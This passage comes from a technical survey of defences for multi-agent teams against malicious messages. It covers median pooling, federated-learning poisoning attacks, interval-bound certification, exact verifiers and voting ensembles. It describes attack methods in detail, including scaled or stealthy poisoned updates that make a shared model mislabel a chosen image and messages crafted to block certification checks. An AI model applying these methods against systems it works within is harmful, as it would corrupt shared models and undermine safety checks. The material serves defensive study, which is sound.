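For one layer of pooling, an attacker who can inject $f$ arbitrary messages can do at least as much as one who can add $f$ edges, because the injected messages can carry the same vectors that the edges would bring in. The edge attacker can't always match the message attacker, because it must choose from vectors that existing nodes hold. With an exact coordinate-wise median, those vectors can move the median to only some points of the box that arbitrary messages can reach.

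The adaptive attack on the Soft Median relied unusually heavily on deleting edges, which removes honest vectors without adding malicious ones. This is harder to reproduce in a multi-agent team, because the attacker would have to block an honest message. Taking over a sender only replaces an honest value with a malicious one.

Honest inputs also tend to agree more in these graphs than they might in a team of agents. In Cora ML, 80% of edges connect nodes of the same class, so a target's neighbours usually support the right prediction. Agents that observe different things are more likely to disagree, so a median may be less robust in a team than the graph results suggest.

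Attacks on node features, the information each node starts with, are closer to attacks on message contents, but researchers have studied them less. Of the seven defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, only SVD-GCN was meant to resist them. In preliminary experiments it gave no considerable protection, even against an attack that was not adapted to it. However, Geisler and colleagues cite strong evidence that changing a graph's edges does more damage than changing its features. That comparison may not hold for messages, because a feature in these citation networks is often a 0 or a 1, while a malicious sender may be able to send any number.

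None of these experiments involves a sequence of decisions or a reward. At most, they show how easily an attacker can change one receiver's action at one moment, but they don't measure how much that change would reduce the team's reward.

### Pooling during training

In federated learning, the pooled vectors are updates to a model's parameters. The attacks by Fang and colleagues described earlier aimed to make the whole model worse, and they raised error rates under both a trimmed mean and a median.

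*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied a narrower attack, in which one of ten agents training a classifier of clothing images tried to make the shared model label a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker while still working well on other pictures. When the server took a weighted average, the attacker multiplied its update by ten to offset the averaging. With a coordinate-wise median, the attacker did not scale its update, but the model still gave the wrong label with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and its overall accuracy remained good.

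The median let this attacker change the aggregate very little. With nine honest updates and one malicious one, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, so the attacker can move each parameter at most halfway from the honest median to the next honest value on either side. The honest agents also had similar data, which tends to keep their updates close together. Even so, small shifts across many parameters were enough to change one decision.

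Bhagoji and colleagues computed the update as they would have for an average, without optimising it through the median. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what the best adaptive attack could achieve.

The result supports one argument against median pooling of messages, which is that a bounded aggregate can still produce a wrong decision when the attacker aims small shifts at that decision. But a classifier has far more parameters than a typical message has numbers, so its attacker has many more small shifts to combine. The attacker can also let these shifts build up in the parameters over several rounds, which is impossible once the weights are frozen.

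The median's success on other pictures is evidence in its favour, but the attacker had no reason to lower overall accuracy, so the experiment does not show how well the median would have prevented that. Robust aggregators for training are mainly designed to make training converge to a good model, and a model can be good on average while getting one chosen picture wrong. Similarly, a team might perform well in most situations and fail in the one an attacker has prepared for.

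Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Krum, a rule that selects the single update with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. They alternated between optimising for the wrong label and keeping the update close to what an honest agent would send. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. When Krum selects a malicious update, the attacker determines the whole aggregate. A minority can do this to a coordinate-wise median only if its target lies in the reachable box. The Krum attack is therefore weaker evidence about median pooling than the other attack, but both succeeded without extreme values.

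Reinforcement learning teams that pool parameters face the same problem during training, as shown by the warning about trimming in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, discussed earlier. This supports the idea that values within the accepted range can do harm, but it does not show that they would change a trained agent's action. Once the agents' parameters are fixed, repeated shifts can accumulate only in the agents' memories or surroundings, for instance when a car drifts a little further out of its lane at each step.

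In another experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, the attacker assumed that the other agents' combined update would be the same as in the previous round, and optimised its own update on that basis. At the second time step, this raised the model's confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82. With the stealthier method they used against Krum, it rose from 0.17 to 0.47. The experiment appears to have used weighted averaging, not a median. An attacker who must send before hearing its teammates' honest messages could use the previous step's messages in the same way, but the estimate would be poor when an honest agent has just seen something new.

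## What can be guaranteed whatever message is sent?

Even a long search can miss the worst input. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small image classifier using PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts. The classifier still recognised the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search under the same perturbation limit found an image that the classifier labelled a two.

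Only a proof can cover every possible message. A receiver that pools messages with a median or trimmed mean can check whether any plausible clean aggregate would have led to a different action. It can also choose an action from each of several small groups of messages and take a vote among those actions. Both methods assume at most $f$ malicious messages and guarantee nothing if there are more.

### Bounding the clean aggregate

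The attacker's reachable box depends on the honest messages, and the receiver does not know which ones are honest. By the definition of the median, the receiver can still bound the clean aggregate using only the messages it received.

Suppose the receiver gets $n = 2m+1$ values in a coordinate, sorted as $y_{(1)} \le \dots \le y_{(n)}$, and the attacker has replaced at most $f \le m$ of them. At least $m+1+f$ of the received values are no greater than $y_{(m+1+f)}$. Undoing the attack changes at most $f$ of these, so at least $m+1$ of the original values are no greater than $y_{(m+1+f)}$, and the original median cannot exceed it. The same argument from the other side gives a lower limit, so the clean aggregate $z_0$ satisfies

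$$y_{(m+1-f)} \;\le\; z_0 \;\le\; y_{(m+1+f)}.$$

The attack can therefore move the median by at most $f$ ranks. Applying this bound in every coordinate gives a box that contains both the clean aggregate and the one the receiver computed. If the receiver's policy prefers the same action throughout the box, the attack did not change the action at that step. The box also contains every other aggregate the same attackers could have produced, so no other message from them would have changed the action either.

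A trimmed mean with $b \ge f$ normally averages the values ranked $b+1$ to $n-b$. To get a lower limit for the clean aggregate, the receiver averages ranks $b+1-f$ to $n-b-f$ instead. For the upper limit, it averages ranks $b+1+f$ to $n-b+f$.

In the three-coordinate example, the receiver takes the median of five messages and the attacker sends (−3, −1, 1). The second-smallest and fourth-smallest values received are −3 and 3 in the first coordinate, and −1 and 1 in the other two. When each coordinate varies between these values, the margin $1 + 0.1z_1 + z_2 - z_3$ ranges from −1.3 to 3.3. Because this range includes both signs, the receiver cannot determine which action it would have taken without the attack. If the constant were 3 instead of 1, the margin would range from 0.7 to 5.3, and the receiver could certify that one malicious message could not have changed its action.

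### How an attacker can block the check

An attacker cannot make the receiver certify a changed action, but it can make the check fail even when the action stays the same. Suppose the constant is 3 and the attacker sends (−100, −100, 100). The median is again (−3, −1, 1), where the margin is 0.7, so the action does not change. But the box now runs from −5 to 3 in the first coordinate, −2 to 1 in the second and −1 to 2 in the third. Its lowest margin is −1.5, so the check fails. The constant would have to exceed 4.5 for the check to succeed whatever the attacker sent.

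The honest values limit this kind of interference if the receiver trims at least twice as many values from each end as there are attackers ($b \ge 2f$). For a median, the condition is $m \ge 2f$, which allows two attackers among nine messages. With three attackers, an extreme malicious value can become one end of the box, and only the message format then limits that end.

A tester running the team in a simulator knows the honest messages, so they can check the attacker's reachable box, which is usually smaller than the box the receiver has to check. The tester's check shows how often an attack could change an action in the states visited during simulation, while the receiver's check is for use in deployment.

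### Interval bounds for neural networks

With a linear margin, the receiver can calculate the lowest value over the box exactly. For a neural network, the simplest method is interval bound propagation, in which the receiver passes the box through the network one layer at a time and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $\beta$ have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

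$$\mu' = W\mu + \beta, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer then raises any negative limit to zero. The receiver trusts its own observation, so it gives those inputs a half-width of zero. Gowal and colleagues put the cost of the whole calculation at about two forward passes.

The limits are always valid but can be much too wide, because the method forgets that different units depend on the same input. Take the margin

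$$g(z) = 1.5 - \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$$

for $z$ between −1 and 1. This equals $1.5 - |z|$, so it never falls below 0.5 and the action is safe. Interval bound propagation lets each ReLU reach 1 at the same time, although one of them is always zero. It gives a lower limit of −0.5, and the check fails.

Gowal and colleagues reduce this problem in the last layer by combining the weights for the two actions before computing the limits. This removes the false alarm in the earlier example with scores of $1+2z$ and $2z$.

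They also found that training can make the limits much tighter. Their loss function combines ordinary accuracy with accuracy at the worst limits, and the permitted perturbation starts at zero and grows during training. When each pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 8.05% of test images had no proof of correct classification, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. For small colour photographs, with changes of up to about 0.03, the figure was still 67.96%. A team could train its receivers similarly, but the size of its boxes would depend on how much honest agents disagree, which designers cannot fix in advance.

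### Tighter bounds and cautious actions

Everett and colleagues use a method that keeps track of how units depend on the input. When a ReLU's input $x$ could be negative or positive, lying between $l$ and $u$, they enclose its output between two straight lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,x \;\le\; \max(0,x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l).$$

In the $1.5 - |z|$ example, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are $(z+1)/2$ and $(1-z)/2$. They add up to 1 for every $z$, so the method gives the exact lower limit of 0.5, and the check succeeds.

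The extra computation is small for the networks tested. On an ordinary processor, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units took an average of 1.85 milliseconds to choose among 11 headings with the bounds and 0.30 milliseconds without them. But only two of that network's inputs were uncertain. A receiver would have to allow for uncertainty in every number in the aggregate, which leaves more ReLUs undecided and loosens the bounds.

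Everett and colleagues also address what an agent should do when it cannot certify its preferred action, which a simple check leaves open. Their agent takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. If driving on is worth between −10 and 2 over the box and braking between −1 and 0, the agent brakes. In a cart-pole balancing task, an attack that changed each input by up to 0.075 reduced the reward from 200 to 105. The reward returned to 200 when the agent allowed for errors of up to 0.1.

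An agent can also be too cautious. In a simulation of walking among pedestrians, an agent that allowed for very large errors ran away from the other pedestrian and never reached its goal. This matters more with pooled messages, because the attacker can widen the box on purpose. A malicious sender might be able to keep a car from ever entering a crossing, even if the sender cannot make it drive into one.

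The guaranteed values are also only as accurate as the network's estimates of future reward, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct. They suggest that some of the excessive caution arose because cautious agents reached situations unlike those in training.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver can settle cases that quick bounds leave open. The best solvers combine bounds with a search that splits the problem into smaller parts. In the $1.5 - |z|$ example, splitting at $z = 0$ switches off one ReLU in each half, so even interval bound propagation gives the exact limit of 0.5. In a large network, the number of splits can grow exponentially.

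The yearly competition for such solvers shows what they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which works in this way, came first. Two of the benchmarks resemble small receiver policies. One has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that choose among five turn advisories for an aircraft, and the time limit is 116 seconds per property. The other has text classifiers with 128 hidden units, checked over boxes with 30 coordinates, and the time limit is 20 seconds.

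Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per check. For one classifier, it failed to finish 14%. Such long time limits are better suited to testing before deployment than to a receiver that must act several times a second.

If a solver finds that some aggregate in the attacker's reachable box changes the action, it returns that aggregate. The tester can then invert the aggregator to get the message, so an exact solver is also the strongest possible attack on a single action. But solvers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. A tester can confirm an attack by running it, but has no equally simple way to confirm a proof that no attack exists.

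### Guarantees for limited changes

Other certified defences for teams cover only limited changes to their inputs. CroMAC, which did badly in the retest by Song and colleagues, guarantees a lower bound on the value of each action. According to *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), this bound holds for perturbations of a learned internal representation. The guarantee therefore covers a malicious message only if the message changes that representation by no more than the assumed limit, and a sender who can transmit anything may exceed that limit.

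*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) samples each agent's action many times under random noise and tests whether the most frequent action has a probability of at least one half. It corrects for testing several agents at once. The result holds with a chosen level of confidence, whereas the box check is deterministic.

### Voting over actions

The attack in the three-coordinate example relies on the median mixing coordinates from different messages. A receiver can prevent this by choosing an action from each message separately and then taking a vote. With the original constant of 1, all four honest messages lead to the preferred action, so it wins by at least four votes to one. The vote therefore guarantees the preferred action in a case where the box check certified nothing.

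Ablated Message Ensemble, the defence by Sun and colleagues, generalises this idea to votes based on $k$ messages each. During training, every agent learns a base policy that sees its own history and $k$ randomly chosen messages. In deployment, the receiver runs the base policy on every group of $k$ messages. It then takes the action with the most votes if actions are discrete, or the median of the proposed actions in each coordinate if they are continuous.

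Larger groups give each vote more information, but they also let each attacker influence more votes. With eight messages, the numbers are:

| Messages per vote | Total votes | Affected by one attacker | By two attackers | By three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 56 | 21 | 36 | 46 |

In general, $f$ malicious messages out of $n$ affect $\binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-f}{k}$ votes. Checking all 28 pairs takes 28 forward passes through the base policy.

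### The theorem for discrete actions

Suppose the winning action receives $u$ votes. The first theorem says that if

$$u > \binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-f}{k},$$

then at least one entirely honest group voted for it. The proof is a counting argument, since the winner has more votes than the attackers can affect. With eight messages taken in pairs and two attackers, the winner needs at least 14 of the 28 votes. The receiver has to check this at every step.

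This guarantee is weaker than the one from the box check. Suppose 13 of the 15 honest pairs would make a car brake and two would make it drive on. If the attackers make all 13 of their pairs vote for driving on, that action wins by 15 votes to 13. The condition holds, because 15 is more than 13, but the car drives on even though most honest pairs would make it brake.

A stricter count can prove that the attack did not change the winner. If each vote is based on a pair of messages, two attackers can affect 13 of the 28 votes. In the worst case, all 13 would have gone to a rival without the attack but went to the winner instead, so the winner is certain only if all 28 votes agree. With one message per vote, seven out of eight votes are enough.

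Sun and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the total reward. If the theorem's condition and the corresponding one for continuous actions both hold at every step, the reward under attack is at least the lowest reward the base policy could obtain without an attack, across all possible choices of honest messages at each step. They suggest estimating this minimum by running the base policy during training, but ordinary runs may not come close to it. An episode of 200 steps with 28 possible pairs at each step has $28^{200}$ sequences of pairs, and an attacker may be able to steer the vote towards a sequence that random sampling would almost never produce.

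### The theorem for continuous actions

For continuous actions, the condition is that more than half of the groups are entirely honest:

$$\binom{n-f}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

When more than half of the message groups are honest, each coordinate of the chosen action lies between the lowest and highest values that honest groups propose. With eight messages taken in pairs, this condition holds for two attackers, because 15 of the 28 pairs are honest, but fails for three, because only ten are. A designer can check the condition before deployment because it depends only on the number of messages, the group size and the number of attackers. If each vote uses one message, the condition holds for any minority of attackers.

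An action between two good actions may not be good. In an example from Sun and colleagues, some honest groups suggest that a car drive at 40 miles per hour and others suggest 50, so 45 should also be safe. But if some groups suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, a median between them could steer the car straight into it. Choosing each coordinate separately can also combine parts of different proposals, as it does with messages.

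They acknowledge that such cases exist and bound the possible loss by

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and $\epsilon_P$ measures how much the probabilities of the next state can differ. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the expected total reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

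The bound is useful only if the range is very narrow or the actions have almost the same effects. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a loss of $0.99\,V_{\max}$ even when $\epsilon_P$ is only 0.01. In a deterministic simulation where different accelerations always lead to different positions, $\epsilon_P$ reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound doesn't exclude any possible loss.

### The tests of the ensemble

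Sun and colleagues tested the ensemble in two main environments. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour and lose reward at every step until they have found it all. When an agent sees another agent's food, it sends that agent a message of eight numbers with the food's location. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they have observed. The agents based each vote on a pair of messages, because pairs are the largest groups that meet the continuous condition with two attackers in either environment.

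The experiments compared the ensemble with an undefended team and with adversarial training, in which agents and attackers take turns learning. In the fixed attacks, malicious senders sent random extreme values in FoodCollector and rearranged or inverted the demand figures in InventoryManager. In the adaptive attack, they used reinforcement learning to learn how to reduce one victim's reward.

Both comparison methods lost a lot of reward under attack, and sometimes did worse than agents with no communication. With one or two attackers, the ensemble earned about as much as without an attack. The guarantee for continuous actions doesn't cover three attackers, but the ensemble still did better than the others in that case.

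In a third test, nine agents each saw small patches of a handwritten digit, exchanged learned messages and classified the whole image. The ensemble again withstood learned attacks, and it also remained accurate when six of the eight messages a receiver got were random. No guarantee covers a malicious majority, so this result mainly confirms that tests with random messages show little about the worst case.

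### How strong was the learned attacker?

Sun and colleagues describe the adaptive attack as a worst case because an optimal attack is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. But an algorithm may not find that solution. In the Atari games, for example, the attacker that learned altered images directly did far less damage than the two-stage one. Messages of eight numbers are far easier to search than images, but the learned attack can still be weaker than the best one.

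The attacker also had limited information. It chose each message from its own observation, without seeing the honest messages of that step. It knew the victim's reward but did not use the victim's weights to compute gradients. The vote also makes learning harder for the attacker, because a slightly better message brings no extra reward until it changes the outcome.

An attacker with the weights and the honest messages could calculate how each candidate message would change the votes it affects. The theorems would still hold against this attacker, but they do not rule out harm, as the vote of 15 to 13 shows. The high rewards in the experiments are therefore evidence about the learned attacker, and the theorems guarantee much less than those rewards suggest.

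### The cost of small groups

A group of two messages cannot contain all the information when it is spread over three or more teammates. Sun and colleagues found that larger groups increased the reward when there was no attack but made agents more vulnerable to malicious messages.

The voting rule limits honest minorities just as it limits attackers. If one teammate has seen a hazard, its warning appears in only seven of the 28 pairs. If two have seen it, the warning appears in 13 pairs, which is still less than half. It takes three to give the warning a majority. With several possible actions, fewer votes may be enough, because the uninformed pairs can vote for different actions. The ensemble's failure in the Hallway task is an extreme case of the same problem.

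Sun and colleagues suggest removing suspicious messages first, so that the receiver can use larger groups. A message looks suspicious if the action it suggests on its own is far from the median action. With 30 agents and three attackers, the largest group that satisfies the continuous condition has five messages. If the receiver correctly removes one malicious message, this rises to eight. The detection is not guaranteed to work, and it could remove the only honest warning.

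In large teams, the receiver can save time by holding the vote among a random sample of the groups, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. With eight messages, two attackers and one randomly chosen pair, the chance that both messages are honest is 15/28, or 54%. Even a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability at each step has only about an 82% chance of holding throughout 200 independent steps. For this reason, Sun and colleagues consider an earlier method for image classifiers unsuitable for long sequences of decisions.

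### Corrupted memory

All these checks assume that everything except the current messages is trustworthy. A receiver that remembers earlier messages may violate this assumption, even if its action was safe at every previous step.

In FoodCollector, for example, each agent keeps the latest message from every teammate, and teammates send a new one only when they see its food. Suppose an attacker can alter two messages per step in transit, choosing different senders each time. If the eight teammates each send one message over four steps, two per step, the attacker can corrupt every stored message without exceeding its limit. An attacker who controlled two fixed teammates could corrupt only two. The guarantee therefore has to count all malicious messages in memory, not just those that arrived in the current step.

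Learned memory is harder to protect because one malicious message can affect the entire internal state. The proof of the reward guarantee matches each run under attack with an honest run that takes the same actions, which works only if both runs also produce the same memory. For the box check, the receiver could track bounds on its memory as well as on the aggregate, but these may widen with every step until they are too wide to certify anything.

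If the agents have no memory, so that their messages depend only on what they currently observe, the box check can cover a whole episode. Suppose every receiver can certify its action at every step. The first actions are then the same as without an attack, so the agents reach the same situation and their honest messages are the same. This holds at every later step too, so the attack cannot have changed the team's reward. After the first uncertified step, the team may be in a different situation. Later certificates then show only that the attacker is not changing the actions there, and the team may already have lost reward by being there.
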